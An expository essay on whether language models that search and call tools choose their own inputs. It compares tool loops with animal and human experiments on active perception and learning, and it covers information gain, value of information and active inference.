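# Do language models that search, browse and call tools choose their own inputs?

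## How a language model with tools obtains its next input

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Most models in wide use now also work with tools. The model writes a search query, a few lines of code or the address of a web page, and a program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input as new text. So part of what the model reads next depends on what it has just written. An animal's actions also constantly affect what it senses next, as when it turns its head and gets a different view. People disagree about how similar the two cases are, and the disagreement starts from a comparison of how brains and models learn.

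### Prediction in brains and in pretraining

In early 2026 the essayist Scott Alexander made a strong form of that comparison in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He argued that dismissing language models as "just" next-token predictors confuses different levels. Evolution could not write your mother's face or the vocabulary of your language into the genome, so it supplied learning algorithms instead. On the theory known as predictive coding, the most powerful of these algorithms guesses the next sense datum, then adjusts the brain's synapses to make better guesses. In Alexander's comparison, AI companies play the role of evolution, and next-token prediction is a "very close (not exact) analogue" of predictive coding. Both kinds of prediction build a model of the world, because knowing that tigers pounce makes it easier to predict what a tiger will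 look and sound like in the next second. People doing arithmetic don't feel that they are predicting anything, even though prediction shaped the way their brains do it.

The comparison also leaves out how a person's actions affect what they perceive next. In the tiger example, a person who hears a rustle in the grass may look toward it or run, and what they see next depends on which they do. In pretraining, the first and largest phase of a model's training, the model's predictions have no such effect. The developers collect an enormous body of text, and the model receives a stretch of it and assigns probabilities to the next token. A procedure compares these with the actual next token and slightly adjusts the weights (the numbers inside the network) so that this token would have been more likely. The model then receives the next token of the document, which is the same whatever the model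 predicted.

Brains and models may both be predictors, but only the brain has influenced what it gets to predict. The Astral Codex Ten essay does not discuss this difference. Alexander does allow that brains and models differ in their algorithms and that some of the differences may matter, so this objection narrows his analogy but does not refute him.

Researchers in active inference had raised the point earlier. Their theory holds that perception and action both serve to reduce the mismatch between predicted and actual sensory input. In *Generating meaning*, Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues call the models that generative AI learns passive. The models inside living organisms have to "capture and control the sensory consequences of action", and an organism that can intervene in its world keeps testing its best guesses. They hold that genuine understanding depends on this. *Active inference goes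 to school* also contrasts the passive learning of current language models with learning through sensorimotor engagement.

Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, accept that there is a gap but think it is smaller. They compare pretraining to having overheard conversation as your only input, with the conversation switching at random every few minutes to other speakers in another year. But in their view a model does act, since its text ends up on web pages, in people's plans and in other software. It mostly lacks a quick way to perceive the effects. They treat passivity as a matter of degree and count live web search as a minimal version of this missing feedback.

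The objection contains two claims that need different evidence. The first, that pretraining has no such loop, is close to true by definition. (The exception is text by an earlier model that ends up in a later model's training data, which is a slow and diluted form of feedback.) The second, that the lack of a loop in pretraining still makes a difference once the model has a search engine, is an empirical claim and could be false. Judging the evidence for or against it requires knowing what physically happens when a language model runs a search.

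### What happens during a tool call

A language model in use works from its weights and its context. Pretraining sets the weights, post-training (the later phases of training) adjusts them, and they normally stay fixed after that. The context is the text or images the model has available when it produces the next token. Each new token is added to the context, and the model computes the following one from the longer text. So even without tools, a good deal of a model's input is soon its own writing, but this process brings in nothing from outside.

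A language model with tools needs a harness, the program around the model, to obtain its next input. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes an agentic language model as a language model plus a harness. The harness is ordinary code that assembles the prompt, reads the model's output, runs the tools and tracks the current state. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's documentation for developers who build on its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model only produces a tool call, a piece of output in a set format that names a tool and the arguments for it.

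The format that OpenAI published for its open gpt-oss models shows most clearly how the program knows when to run a tool. The developer first lists the available tools in the context. The model ends a tool call with one special marker and a finished answer with another, and the program must stop generating at either. Otherwise the model might go on to invent the tool's result. After a tool call, the program reads the tool's name and the arguments, such as a weather service and "San Francisco", and runs the request. It adds the result to the context as a message labelled with the tool's name. Then it sends everything back to the model, including the reasoning that led up to the call, and generation resumes. Developers normally drop old reasoning from the context once the model has given a final answer, but OpenAI instructs them to keep it across a tool call.

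OpenAI's format labels every message with a role, such as user, assistant or tool. These labels at least partly address a concern of Kulveit and colleagues, who pointed out that a model's output becomes part of its own "sensory" state with nothing to distinguish it from input. They compared this to a person who cannot tell their own actions from outside influences. A given model may still not make good use of the labels.

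*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes a good example of a question that takes more than one search. The paper describes a model with seven billion weights, trained to use a search engine over a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. One test question is "Curious is a women's fragrance by a singer born in what city and state?" The model writes a line of reasoning and then the query "Curious fragrance information" between two markers. At the closing marker, the harness stops generation, sends the query to the search engine and pastes the results into the context between another pair of markers. The pasted passage describes Curious as a perfume by Britney Spears for Elizabeth Arden. The model then writes the query "Britney Spears birthplace", and the passage returned gives McComb, Mississippi.

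The second query very probably depends on the first result. Spears's name is not in the question. The model could have drawn it from its weights, but a version that the team trained without a search engine took the singer to be Beyoncé and answered Houston, so the name more likely came from the passage. Confirming this would require replacing the name in the passage with another singer's and checking whether the second query changed to match.

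The model also ran a third search, for "McComb, Mississippi location". Just before it, the model writes that Spears was born in McComb, Mississippi, and that it now needs to find out which city and state that is. The search looks more like an attempt to find something the model had already written than the self-verification Jin and colleagues take it to be.

Much of what entered this context was outside the model's control. The researchers picked the encyclopedia, capped the number of searches, and had the search engine return only the three passages it ranked highest for each query. If the model produced neither a query nor an answer, the harness inserted a sentence that a programmer had written in the first person, as if the model were speaking, saying that the action had been incorrect and that it should rethink. The model then continued from that sentence.

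Language models contain a mechanism called attention, which works on tokens already in the context. For each position in the text, it assigns weights to those tokens and draws more information from the ones with higher weights. Despite its name, attention does not select the model's input. While the model composed its second query, attention could give more weight to "Britney Spears" than to the magnolia and pear in the perfume's list of notes, but all of those tokens were already in the context. No weighting of the original question could have brought in the passage on Spears's birth, which the model obtained with a three-word query.

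### Degrees of involvement

How much a model's output affects what it reads next depends on the setup, and the answer to the Curious question would differ between setups.

Without tools, a language model answers the user's typed question from its weights. Its output still has some effect on its later input, because the user reads the reply and types a response. A model that asks a clarifying question will get different text back from one that guesses. But this effect depends on the user, who can ignore the question.

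In fixed retrieval, a program selects the documents that enter the context. The common form is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The harness uses the user's question as the search query and adds the top passages to the context before the model generates any tokens. For the Curious question, this search would probably find the article on the perfume, but it is less likely to find the singer's birthplace because the singer's name is not in the question. Some pipelines add a router, a separate component that determines whether a question needs retrieval. *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026) compares such a pipeline with a design in which, at each step, the model can either retrieve again or answer.

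In a design between these two, the model writes a single query itself and must work with whatever comes back. Papers differ on how much this changes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025) describes the model as issuing the query even in the standard RAG pipeline, but still classes it as a "largely passive consumer of evidence", even in versions that allow several rounds. It considers a search active when the model determines when, where and how to search. *A-RAG* (2026) has stricter criteria. The model must be free to choose its own strategy, the number of rounds must adapt to what it finds, and each call must depend on the results of earlier ones. Of the methods compared in the paper, only A-RAG meets all three criteria. The criteria are sensible, though they come from the same paper that proposes the method. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the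 Agentic Era* (2026) treats the model's control over retrieval as a matter of degree, ranging from single decisions to the entire search.

The Curious transcript is near the far end of that range, with many calls in a loop. Commercial systems work the same way. When Anthropic runs web search on its own servers, one user request can trigger several searches, and the loop continues until the model stops calling tools or reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

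Giving a model this much control does not by itself get it better input. Before training their own system, Jin and colleagues tested an off-the-shelf version of the seven-billion-weight model on seven sets of factual questions. With fixed retrieval, it gave the exact reference answer 30.4 percent of the time on average. With two methods that only prompted it to search repeatedly, it averaged 23.9 and 20.6 percent. Both methods did better than fixed retrieval on Bamboogle, a set of questions that each require combining several facts, scoring 22.4 and 29.6 percent against 20.8. This was a small model from 2024, and repeated searching may well help a stronger one. Still, *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, from late 2026, also concludes that a fixed workflow can be cheaper and more reliable for simple queries.

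Nothing described so far changes the model's weights. Developers can change them during post-training by letting the model make tool calls and adjusting the weights according to the results. Jin and colleagues did this by rewarding correct final answers. Anthropic reports that it optimized Claude on thousands of successful runs that used the exact formats of certain tools, and that Claude calls those tools more reliably than custom tools that do the same job.

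In the last arrangement, ordinary use changes the weights. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in a survey of agentic reasoning, distinguish systems that search and plan with frozen weights from those that post-training alters. Deployed models usually have frozen weights, so searching does not change them. Kulveit and colleagues describe three ways use could affect weights: a model's published output may end up in its successor's training data, developers may fine-tune later versions on users' conversations, or the system may update continuously from its own outputs and the replies to them. They rank these by how tight the feedback is, meaning how soon it arrives, how much of the earlier model survives in the later one, and how much of the training data comes from the interaction.

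### Control, guidance and learning

"Choosing one's input" can therefore mean several things, and three conditions help distinguish them. The control condition requires that the system's output causally change its next observation, where an observation is anything that enters the context from outside the model. The guidance condition requires that the choice of observation depend on what the system lacks or expects to learn. The learning condition requires that the chosen observations then change the system, in its context or its weights. A system can meet one condition and fail another, so the evidence from animals, people and models has to be judged against each condition separately.

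An ordinary tool loop meets the control condition by construction. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexMCP*, a benchmark with more than 300 tools for simulated software such as messaging and share trading, define a tool as a function

$$t : S \times A \to S \times O.$$

A tool takes the current state of the environment ($S$) and the arguments in the model's call ($A$), and returns an observation ($O$) and a possibly altered state. If the state stays the same but the arguments change, the observation generally changes too. For example, the same encyclopedia returns different passages for "Britney Spears birthplace" and "Beyoncé birthplace". If a tool alters the state, for instance by sending a message, the call can also affect observations many steps later. Sometimes the arguments make no difference, as when a search engine is down and returns the same error for every query, but even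 then the model would not have received the error without making the call.

This argument depends only on how the system's outputs are connected to its inputs, not on any facts about the model. A script that searched for random dictionary words would satisfy the control condition just as well, and so would a thermostat, whose switching changes the temperature it measures next. Someone can accept all of this and still doubt that language models select their input the way brains do, because the dispute is about guidance and learning.

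The Curious transcript gives mixed evidence that missing information guides the model's queries. In the second query, the model asks for exactly the fact it was missing, but in the third it asks for one it already had. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, models with full control over their tool calls showed a related failure, often skipping checks of the environment that the task required. Even an apt query is weak evidence on its own. People who want to know where a product's maker was born look up the maker and then the birthplace, and a model could reproduce that order from the text it has read without registering what it lacks. A proper test has to keep the task the same, vary what the system already knows, and see whether the queries change accordingly.

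An input can meet the learning condition by changing what the model writes next or, in a more demanding sense, by changing its weights. The passage about the perfume changed what the model wrote next, and would keep doing so for as long as it stayed in the context. It did not change the weights, or would not have in a deployed model. In pretraining, any token can alter the weights, but the model chose none of them. An animal can choose where to look, and a single glance can leave a lasting trace in its brain. A language model comes closest to this when developers train it inside a tool loop, though they still set the questions and decide what earns a reward.

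## Experiments on animals and people who choose what they see

### Kittens that walked and kittens that rode

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein separated seeing the world from moving through it. They raised kittens in the dark and let them see only in pairs, inside a lit carousel. One kitten walked about freely, and a mechanism pulled the other along with it, so that the second kitten got equivalent visual stimulation without being able to walk. The kittens did this for three hours a day for eight weeks, according to *Rediscovering Richard Held* (Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo, 2020). Held and Hein then tested them on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a surface just beneath it on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but those that had been pulled showed no sign of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that visually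 guided behavior needs self-produced movement to develop.

A follow-up study addressed the concern that riding had made kittens reluctant to move in response to what they saw. Each kitten had both kinds of experience, with one eye receiving visual stimulation during walks and the other during rides. On the cliff, the same kitten succeeded with the eye it had used while walking and failed with the other, which general reluctance can't explain. Boredom still could, because a kitten that pays little attention during rides will learn little through the eye that is open then.

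Researchers who later repeated the carousel study suspected that attention mattered. They let some of the riding kittens watch toy cars race around a track, and let others start a go-cart by lifting their heads against a switch. Bermejo and colleagues report that the more attentive kittens discriminated depth on the visual cliff, while kittens with similar exposure to light but nothing to hold their attention did not. The kittens watching the toy cars could not control them, so attention seems to have mattered more than walking for this skill.

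The riding kittens were never wholly passive. Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020), in *Where Is the Action in Perception*, point out that kittens in every version of the experiment could still move their heads and eyes, and so could learn how those movements changed the view. Hein, in *Report of Progress and Proposed Studies*, later took up the idea that eye movements have to come first in the development of all visually coordinated movement. It is also unclear what the cliff test measures, because a riding kitten may have seen the drop well but not yet learned to use what it saw to guide its legs.

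The walking kittens clearly met the control condition, since their steps changed what they saw. They also met the demanding version of the learning condition, because the experience left them with a lasting skill. The experiment provides almost no evidence about guidance, as it gave the kittens nothing to find out and did not test whether they walked toward what they were unsure of. The walkers' advantage cannot have come from better visual input, since both kittens in each pair saw nearly the same things.

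Held's experiments on adults suggest that control alone is not enough either. People wore prisms that shifted their view to one side. Those who walked around gradually adapted, but those pushed in a wheelchair by an experimenter did not. The researchers then let people operate the wheelchair themselves. These people controlled what they saw next, just as the walkers did, but still did not adapt. Held's explanation was that the feedback has to come from the behavior that needs correcting, in this case walking.

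Other laboratories had trouble reproducing this work. Several found no significant difference between active and passive movement, and some found adaptation with no movement at all. According to Bermejo and colleagues, researchers at the time more or less agreed that self-produced movement helps adaptation but is not essential.

### Efference copy

Unlike a passenger's brain, a walker's brain has sent the legs a command to move. In a model that influenced Held, the brain keeps a copy of each outgoing motor command, the efference copy, and uses it to predict how the senses should change. It compares this prediction with the input that arrives. If the two agree, the movement caused the change. Any difference points to something in the outside world. Input caused by one's own movement is called reafference, and all other input is called exafference. When you run, the whole scene streams backward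 across your eyes. Your brain discounts this expected motion, so a dog crossing your path stands out.

Some of the best evidence for such a comparison comes from mice running in virtual reality. *Visuomotor Coupling Shapes a Sensorimotor Circuit in Mouse Cortex* (Attinger, 2018) describes neurons in the primary visual cortex that respond when experimenters briefly break the link between the animal's running and the movement of the scene. Activity during running would prove little by itself, because running and arousal also change activity in this area more generally, as *Action and learning shape the activity of neuronal circuits* (Pakan, Francioni and Rochefort, 2018) notes. But Attinger and colleagues also raised mice with either normal or random coupling between running and vision, and found that the mismatch responses depended strongly on this upbringing. Mice that grow up without the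 coupling lack these responses until they first experience it (Widmer et al., 2022). Attinger's group traced the prediction of the scene's movement to a secondary motor area that projects to the visual cortex.

So at least part of the visual cortex learns how the animal's own movements change its input. This is a reason to care about the control condition, but it isn't evidence of guidance, because an animal could predict the effects of its eye movements perfectly and still look around at random. The comparison with language models is also loose, since the role labels in a tool loop mark which text came from a tool, whereas an efference copy supplies a forecast of the input.

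Froese and Ortiz-Garin object that random coupling deprived the mice of both their influence over the scene and any regular relation between movement and vision. Losing that regular relation might alone explain why their visual cortex developed differently. To keep the regularity and remove only the influence, they attached two handheld sensors, which turned distance into vibration, to the same wooden bar. One person moved the bar while another rested a hand on it, and both judged which of two objects was wider, one of 5 centimeters and one of 8. Across 35 pairs of participants, there was no evidence that moving the bar oneself made a difference. Several participants reported strategies that didn't involve perceiving space, and all were adults with fully developed senses, so the result is weak evidence about kittens. It does suggest that once perception is mature, causing the movement oneself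 may matter less than the information the movement provides.

### Where people look next

Unlike the carousel kittens, a person searching for their keys has a goal, so we can judge how well the person chooses where to look. Human vision is sharp only near the center of gaze, so each eye movement determines which part of a scene the person will see well next.

Najemnik and Geisler (2005), in *Optimal eye movement strategies in visual search*, hid a small striped patch at one of 85 places in a disc of visual noise with the same mix of coarse and fine detail as natural scenes. They counted the fixations, pauses of about 280 milliseconds between eye movements, that people needed to find it. They had also measured how visible the patch was to each observer at 25 points across the visual field, and they used these measurements to calculate how well an ideal searcher with the same eyes would do.

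The ideal searcher starts with a probability for each location and updates it after every fixation. In the simpler case, where the noise is independent from one fixation to the next, the probability that the target is at location $i$ after $T$ fixations is

$$p_i(T)=\frac{\mathrm{prior}(i)\,\exp\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} d'^{\,2}_{ik(t)}W_{ik(t)}\right)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathrm{prior}(j)\,\exp\left(\sum_{t=1}^{T} d'^{\,2}_{jk(t)}W_{jk(t)}\right)}.$$

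Here $k(t)$ is the point on which the eyes rest during fixation $t$, $W$ is the searcher's visual response to a location, and $d'$ is how visible the target would be there from that resting point. Evidence from near the center of gaze therefore counts for more. If one location becomes probable enough, the search ends. If not, the searcher looks next at

$$k_{\mathrm{opt}}(T+1)=\arg\max_{k}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_i(T)\,p(C\mid i,k),$$

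where $p(C\mid i,k)$ is the chance of then naming the right location, given that the target is at $i$ and the eyes move to $k$. (This rule maximizes accuracy. Maximizing expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty, is a closely related goal.) The best place to look is often not the likeliest location. It may lie in the middle of several good candidates, or in an unlikely region that is worth ruling out.

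People needed nearly as few fixations as the ideal searcher. They did far better than a simulated searcher that processed everything perfectly but looked at random points, even when it never looked at the same point twice. So where people look must depend on what they have already seen. They managed this with a poor memory for visual detail, because combining information from more than one or two fixations back helps little in this task, and a rough memory of where they have already looked is enough.

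The close match is weaker evidence that people follow the ideal rule. A simulated searcher that always looked at the most likely location needed only half a fixation to two fixations more than the ideal, so the number of fixations hardly distinguishes someone who seeks information from someone who checks the best guess. The pattern of fixations is better evidence. People's fixations formed a ring around the center of the display, as the ideal searcher's did, but the best-guess searcher's did not. Another weakness is that the main observers were the study's two authors, although a third person who didn't know its purpose searched about as well.

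Later work has found poorer performance. In one experiment with a display of only three items, the best strategy changed abruptly with the spacing between them. No observer changed strategy, and all performed far below the ideal.

Visual search still meets the guidance condition much more clearly than the carousel experiment does, even if people follow a cruder rule than the optimal one. It meets the learning condition only in the weaker sense. Each glance changes what the person believes about the target for the next second or two, much as a search result affects a language model's answer while it remains in the context. Najemnik and Geisler did not test whether any effect lasted longer.

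### When two people learn from the same examples

Choosing your own examples could help you learn in two ways. You might pick better examples, which would be just as useful to anyone else. Or you might pick examples that address what you in particular are unsure about at that moment, which would help you more than they help another person. Comparing people who choose their examples with people who see random ones cannot separate these two benefits.

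Markant and Gureckis (2014), in *Is it better to select or to receive*, separated the benefit of good data from any benefit of choosing it by adding a "yoked" group. Each yoked participant saw the exact sequence of examples that another participant had chosen. If the benefit came only from good data, the yoked learners should have done as well as the choosers.

*When does passive learning improve the effectiveness of active learning* (MacDonald and Frank, 2016) describes the task in detail and repeats it online. Participants learned which of two television channels various loop antennas receive. The antennas differed in size and angle, and in the easier version the channel depended only on whether one of these was above or below a cutoff. Choosers designed an antenna and saw its channel. In the first replication, with 52 people, choosers classified new antennas more accurately than people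 who had seen random ones (an effect of 0.73 standard deviations, against 0.47 in the original). Choosers whose antennas lay closer to the true cutoff also learned more, as one would expect if better data help.

In a second replication, yoked learners did worse than choosers despite seeing identical antennas. This suggests that it also mattered how well the examples fit the learner, or that recipients lacked something else that choosers had.

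Markant and Gureckis attribute the gap to hypothesis-dependent sampling bias, meaning that people collect data to test the hypothesis they have in mind. Suppose that small antennas receive channel 1 and large ones channel 2, and that Ana is wondering whether the cutoff is at size 300 or 320. She tries 310 and gets channel 2, so she can rule out 320. Ben, who is watching, has been wondering whether the cutoff is 200 or 250. An antenna of size 310 would receive channel 2 in either case, so Ana's observation doesn't help him decide between them.

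The benefit of fit depends on people considering only a few hypotheses at a time. A learner that kept track of every possible cutoff, and started from the same beliefs as Ana, would learn exactly as much from her examples as from its own. Fit therefore helps partly because it makes up for people's mental limits, and a learner with different limits might need it less.

Fit may not explain the whole gap between choosers and yoked learners. In *Do it yourself*, Brod, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested 95 children aged five to seven on what determines how much water an object displaces. Half of them predicted each outcome before seeing it. The others saw predictions that they were told came from another child, but that came from a statistical model matched to each child's initial beliefs. The predictions did not affect which outcomes the children saw. Children who made their own predictions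 scored 91 percent on the later test, while the others scored 81 percent. On problems that required them to apply the idea in new ways, the scores were 75 and 67 percent.

These differences are modest, Brod and colleagues used one-sided tests, and the groups did not differ significantly in how much they improved. But neither group chose its evidence, so by design the study does not meet the control condition. If the effect is real, part of the apparent benefit of choosing one's input comes from having to commit to an answer, or from feeling in charge. The children who predicted for themselves did report more autonomy, though not more motivation.

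People's choices of what to learn about also depart from the ideal in consistent ways. Markant, Settles and Gureckis, in *Self-directed learning favors local, rather than global, uncertainty*, found that people prefer examples that decide between two possibilities over examples that are uncertain across all the possibilities. Markant and Gureckis (2014), in *A preference for the unpredictable over the informative during self-directed learning*, describe a bias toward unpredictable outcomes, even when others are more informative. The result of a coin toss, for example, is unpredictable but teaches you nothing about the next one. In *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty*, people generally explored the option they knew less about, but chose the more familiar one when they were very unsure about both. This reduced the information they received without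 impairing what they learned.

A bad hypothesis can also lead people to collect poor data. In the original antenna study, choosing didn't help when the true rule differed from the kind people expected, although MacDonald and Frank did find a benefit in that case. Markant (2019), in *Effects of Biased Hypothesis Generation on Self-Directed Category Learning*, found that the way a task represented its features biased the rules people considered. People who choose their own evidence can keep collecting examples that fit a mistaken idea, while random examples would at least have covered the other possibilities.

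### Input that people do not choose

A brain selects only some of what it senses. A person can decide to look out of the window but not which car drives past, and will also see much that they weren't looking for. The purpose of efference copy is to separate self-caused input from the rest, so it would have little use if all input were self-caused.

People also learn a lot from material that others selected. A reader may pick a history book but doesn't choose which documents the historian consulted. Brod and colleagues cite classroom studies in which children often learned more from explicit instruction than from doing their own experiments. They suggest that the instructed children may have received more relevant evidence. If so, the benefit again came from better data, this time chosen by a teacher.

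Receiving examples can prepare people to choose their own. In MacDonald and Frank's final experiment, people who saw random antennas and then designed their own did better than people who designed first. They also designed more informative antennas, though practice may explain some of that, since they designed second. A language model follows a similar order, since it is pretrained before it uses a search engine.

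But the people in that experiment had spent years handling objects and asking questions before they saw their first antenna, and what people get from watching may depend partly on what they have already done themselves. *Active inference goes to school* describes three-month-olds who could neither grasp toys properly nor make sense of other people's grasping. After a chance to pick up toys with Velcro mittens, they recognized the same action when an experimenter performed it. A short block of random antennas given to adults therefore cannot show how well passive learning works without earlier experience of acting.

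## Theories of choosing observations and what they say about language models

The ideal searcher in the visual search experiment chose each fixation by calculating how much it would improve the final answer. The same kind of calculation applies to a search query. Its two standard forms are expected information gain, which measures how much you are likely to learn from an observation, and value of information, which measures how much better the observation will let you act.

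### Two measures of a good question

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If an unknown state $s$ has probabilities $p(s)$, its entropy, the uncertainty about it, is

$$H(s)=-\sum_s p(s)\log_2 p(s).$$

Eight equally likely possibilities amount to 3 bits, because three yes/no questions that each halve the field are enough to find the right one. The expected information gain of a question $q$ is the entropy before the answer $o$ minus the average entropy after it:

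$$\mathrm{EIG}(q)=H(s)-\mathbb{E}_{o}\left[H(s\mid o,q)\right].$$

Suppose a model needs to find a singer's birthplace, has narrowed it down to eight American towns, and gives each the same probability. Its uncertainty is 3 bits. Four of the towns are in Mississippi, so checking whether the singer was born in that state leaves four towns either way. That reduces the uncertainty to 2 bits, a gain of 1 bit. Checking whether the town is McComb gains all 3 bits if the answer is yes, but the chance of that is only one in eight. A no leaves seven towns and gains 0.19 bits, so the average gain is about 0.54 bits. Checking whether the singer was born in the United States gains 0 bits, because all eight towns are there.

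These figures assume a source that always answers correctly. In general, the gain equals the unpredictability of the answer minus the unpredictability that would remain even if you knew the truth:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q)=H(o\mid q)-\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[H(o\mid s,q)\right].$$

For a coin toss both terms are 1 bit, so you learn nothing about the singer, even though the result is unpredictable. In Markant and Gureckis's study, the people who preferred unpredictable outcomes to informative ones were in effect looking only at the first term. An unreliable source also lowers the gain. If the source is wrong one time in ten, the Mississippi question yields about 0.53 bits, slightly less than the McComb question yields with a source that is always right.

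The number of bits does not settle whether an observation is worth its cost. For that, decision theorists use a rule that Ronald Howard published in 1966. Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026), in *Before Agents Decide*, apply it to language models with tools. If $I$ is the current evidence, $I_e$ the evidence after an information-gathering action $e$, $c(e)$ the cost of that action, and $V(I)$ the expected value of the best decision the system can make on evidence $I$, the system should choose

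$$e^*=\arg\max_{e}\left\{\mathbb{E}\left[V(I_e)\mid I,e\right]-c(e)\right\}.$$

One option is to decide at once without gathering anything, which carries no penalty. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, and a search leads to the right answer 95 percent of the time but subtracts 0.05 from the score. Searching then has an expected score of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If a model gives its own answer a 70 percent chance of being right, answering at once has an expected score of 0.70, so it should search. At 92 percent it should answer at once, because searching would raise its chance of being right by 0.03 but subtract 0.05.

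The two measures can conflict. If a model is 97 percent sure which of two answers is right, the same search would gain it about a tenth of a bit of information but would be worthless even if it were free. Even if the result contradicted the model's answer, that answer would still be more likely to be right, so the model should give it whatever the search returned.

Both measures are standards for the guidance condition, since they rank observations by the system's current uncertainty. They also require the system to estimate that uncertainty accurately. A model that is right 70 percent of the time but has 95 percent confidence in its answers will skip searches it should make.

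### Active inference and the dark room

Active inference starts from a different quantity. The surprise of an observation is the negative logarithm of its probability under the system's model of the world, so improbable observations are surprising whether or not anyone feels surprised. A system usually can't calculate this directly, because it would have to consider everything that might have caused the observation. It can calculate an upper bound, the variational free energy, which Wen (2025), in *The Missing Reward*, writes as

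$$F=D_{KL}\left[q(s)\,\|\,p(s)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{q(s)}\left[\ln p(o\mid s)\right].$$

Here $p(s)$ is the system's beliefs before the observation and $q(s)$ is its beliefs afterwards. The first term is the distance between the two, and the second rewards beliefs that predict the observation well. A system can lower its free energy by changing its beliefs or by changing what it observes. Kulveit illustrated the second route with a cup of tea in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024). A person who predicts that they will be holding the cup, but isn't holding it, can make the prediction true by picking it up.

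Minimizing surprise seems to be the wrong way to choose questions. The average surprise of an answer is its entropy, which is 1 bit for the Mississippi question, 0.54 bits for the McComb question and 0 for the question about the United States. A system that chose observations only to minimize surprise would therefore choose questions it could already answer. By the same reasoning, it would look for a dark, silent room and stay there, which is why critics call this the dark-room problem.

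Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, debate the problem in the form of a conversation. Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who developed the theory, replies that surprise depends on the model as well as on the input. An animal that expects food, light and company will find a dark room very surprising and leave. Some animals live in caves, and their models have evolved to expect it. Thornton objects that if the theory allows a system any expectations at all, it seems true by definition, and if it allows none, it predicts very stupid behavior. Clark shares some of this worry, because the theory fits an enormous range of lifestyles and so explains little about any one of them.

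A 2026 review of the textbook *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* quotes a recent version of the dark-room objection by the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith and repeats Friston's reply. That reply covers only part of the problem, because a system that expects a varied world will leave the room but could still ask questions whose answers it already knows. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes why animals avoid empty rooms from why they actively explore. *The Problems with Prediction* likewise treats the dark room as several problems, one of which is to account for exploration.

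Schwartenbeck and colleagues propose that a system should make its likely outcomes match its desired ones. They show that this amounts to maximizing expected utility plus the entropy of the outcomes. When several outcomes are equally desirable, the system will try to visit all of them. This explains a taste for variety, such as choosing a different chocolate bar each time, but it doesn't yet explain asking good questions, because outcomes can have high entropy without being informative, as with a coin toss.

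### Expected free energy

The usual remedy today is to have the system choose actions by their expected free energy. *Active Inference for Self-Organizing Multi-LLM Systems* (2024), which describes a system built around language models, uses a form that separates its two parts. For a plan of action $\pi$, and with logarithms in base 2,

$$G_\pi=-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\Big[D_{KL}\left[q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,q(s\mid\pi)\right]\Big]}_{\text{information gain}}-\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\left[\log_2 p(o)\right]}_{\text{pragmatic value}}.$$

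The system chooses the plan with the lowest $G$. The first part of $G$ is the expected information gain defined above. In the second part, $p(o)$ now encodes the system's preferences instead of its predictions, with high probabilities for preferred observations.

If the model in the example has no preference between yes and no, the second part adds 1 bit to every question's score. The Mississippi question then scores 0, the McComb question 0.46, and the question about the United States 1, which ranks them correctly. A coin toss also scores 1, because it provides no information about the birthplace. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) calls this an elegant solution to the dark-room problem.

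The result depends heavily on the preferences, though. If the system strongly prefers to hear yes, with a probability of 0.9 against 0.1 for no, the Mississippi question now scores 0.74 and the question about the United States 0.15. The best choice, at almost exactly 0, is to ask whether the town is somewhere other than McComb, which will probably get a yes and rules out very little. Information still affects the score, but a strong enough preference outweighs it. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) instead describes expected free energy as information gain with costs or constraints added.

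Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, note that the information term is the same quantity statisticians maximize when they design experiments, following work by Dennis Lindley in 1956. They also derive a second form of expected free energy, made up of risk and ambiguity. Risk is the distance between what the system expects to happen and what it prefers. Ambiguity is how uncertain the observations would remain even if the true state were known, so a system that minimizes it favors places where the evidence is easy to interpret. They connect this to the streetlight effect, in which a person who has lost their keys at night first looks under the lamp. A model that favored sources with clear answers over those most likely to cover its question would make a similar mistake.

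It's less clear why a system that minimizes surprise should also seek information. *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020) argues against the common explanation that expected free energy is just ordinary free energy projected into the future. In the formula for $F$ above, a large change of belief increases $F$. Applied unchanged to the future, the formula would therefore make a system avoid observations that are likely to change its beliefs a lot. Expected free energy contains the same term with the opposite sign, so it favors those observations. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) makes the same argument, and *Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) finds that the standard definition needs an approximation beyond averaging over future observations. Da Costa and colleagues derive expected free energy without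 that approximation, but they rely on the physical assumption that large bodies such as people respond deterministically to their surroundings.

The sign change suggests that a system does not become curious just by getting better at prediction, and that evolution or a designer has to separately supply the drive to seek information. Pretraining has no term for information gain, and nowhere to put one, because the text is already fixed. A pretrained model may still write good questions by imitating the people who wrote its training text, but this would not show that its questions depend on what it doesn't know.

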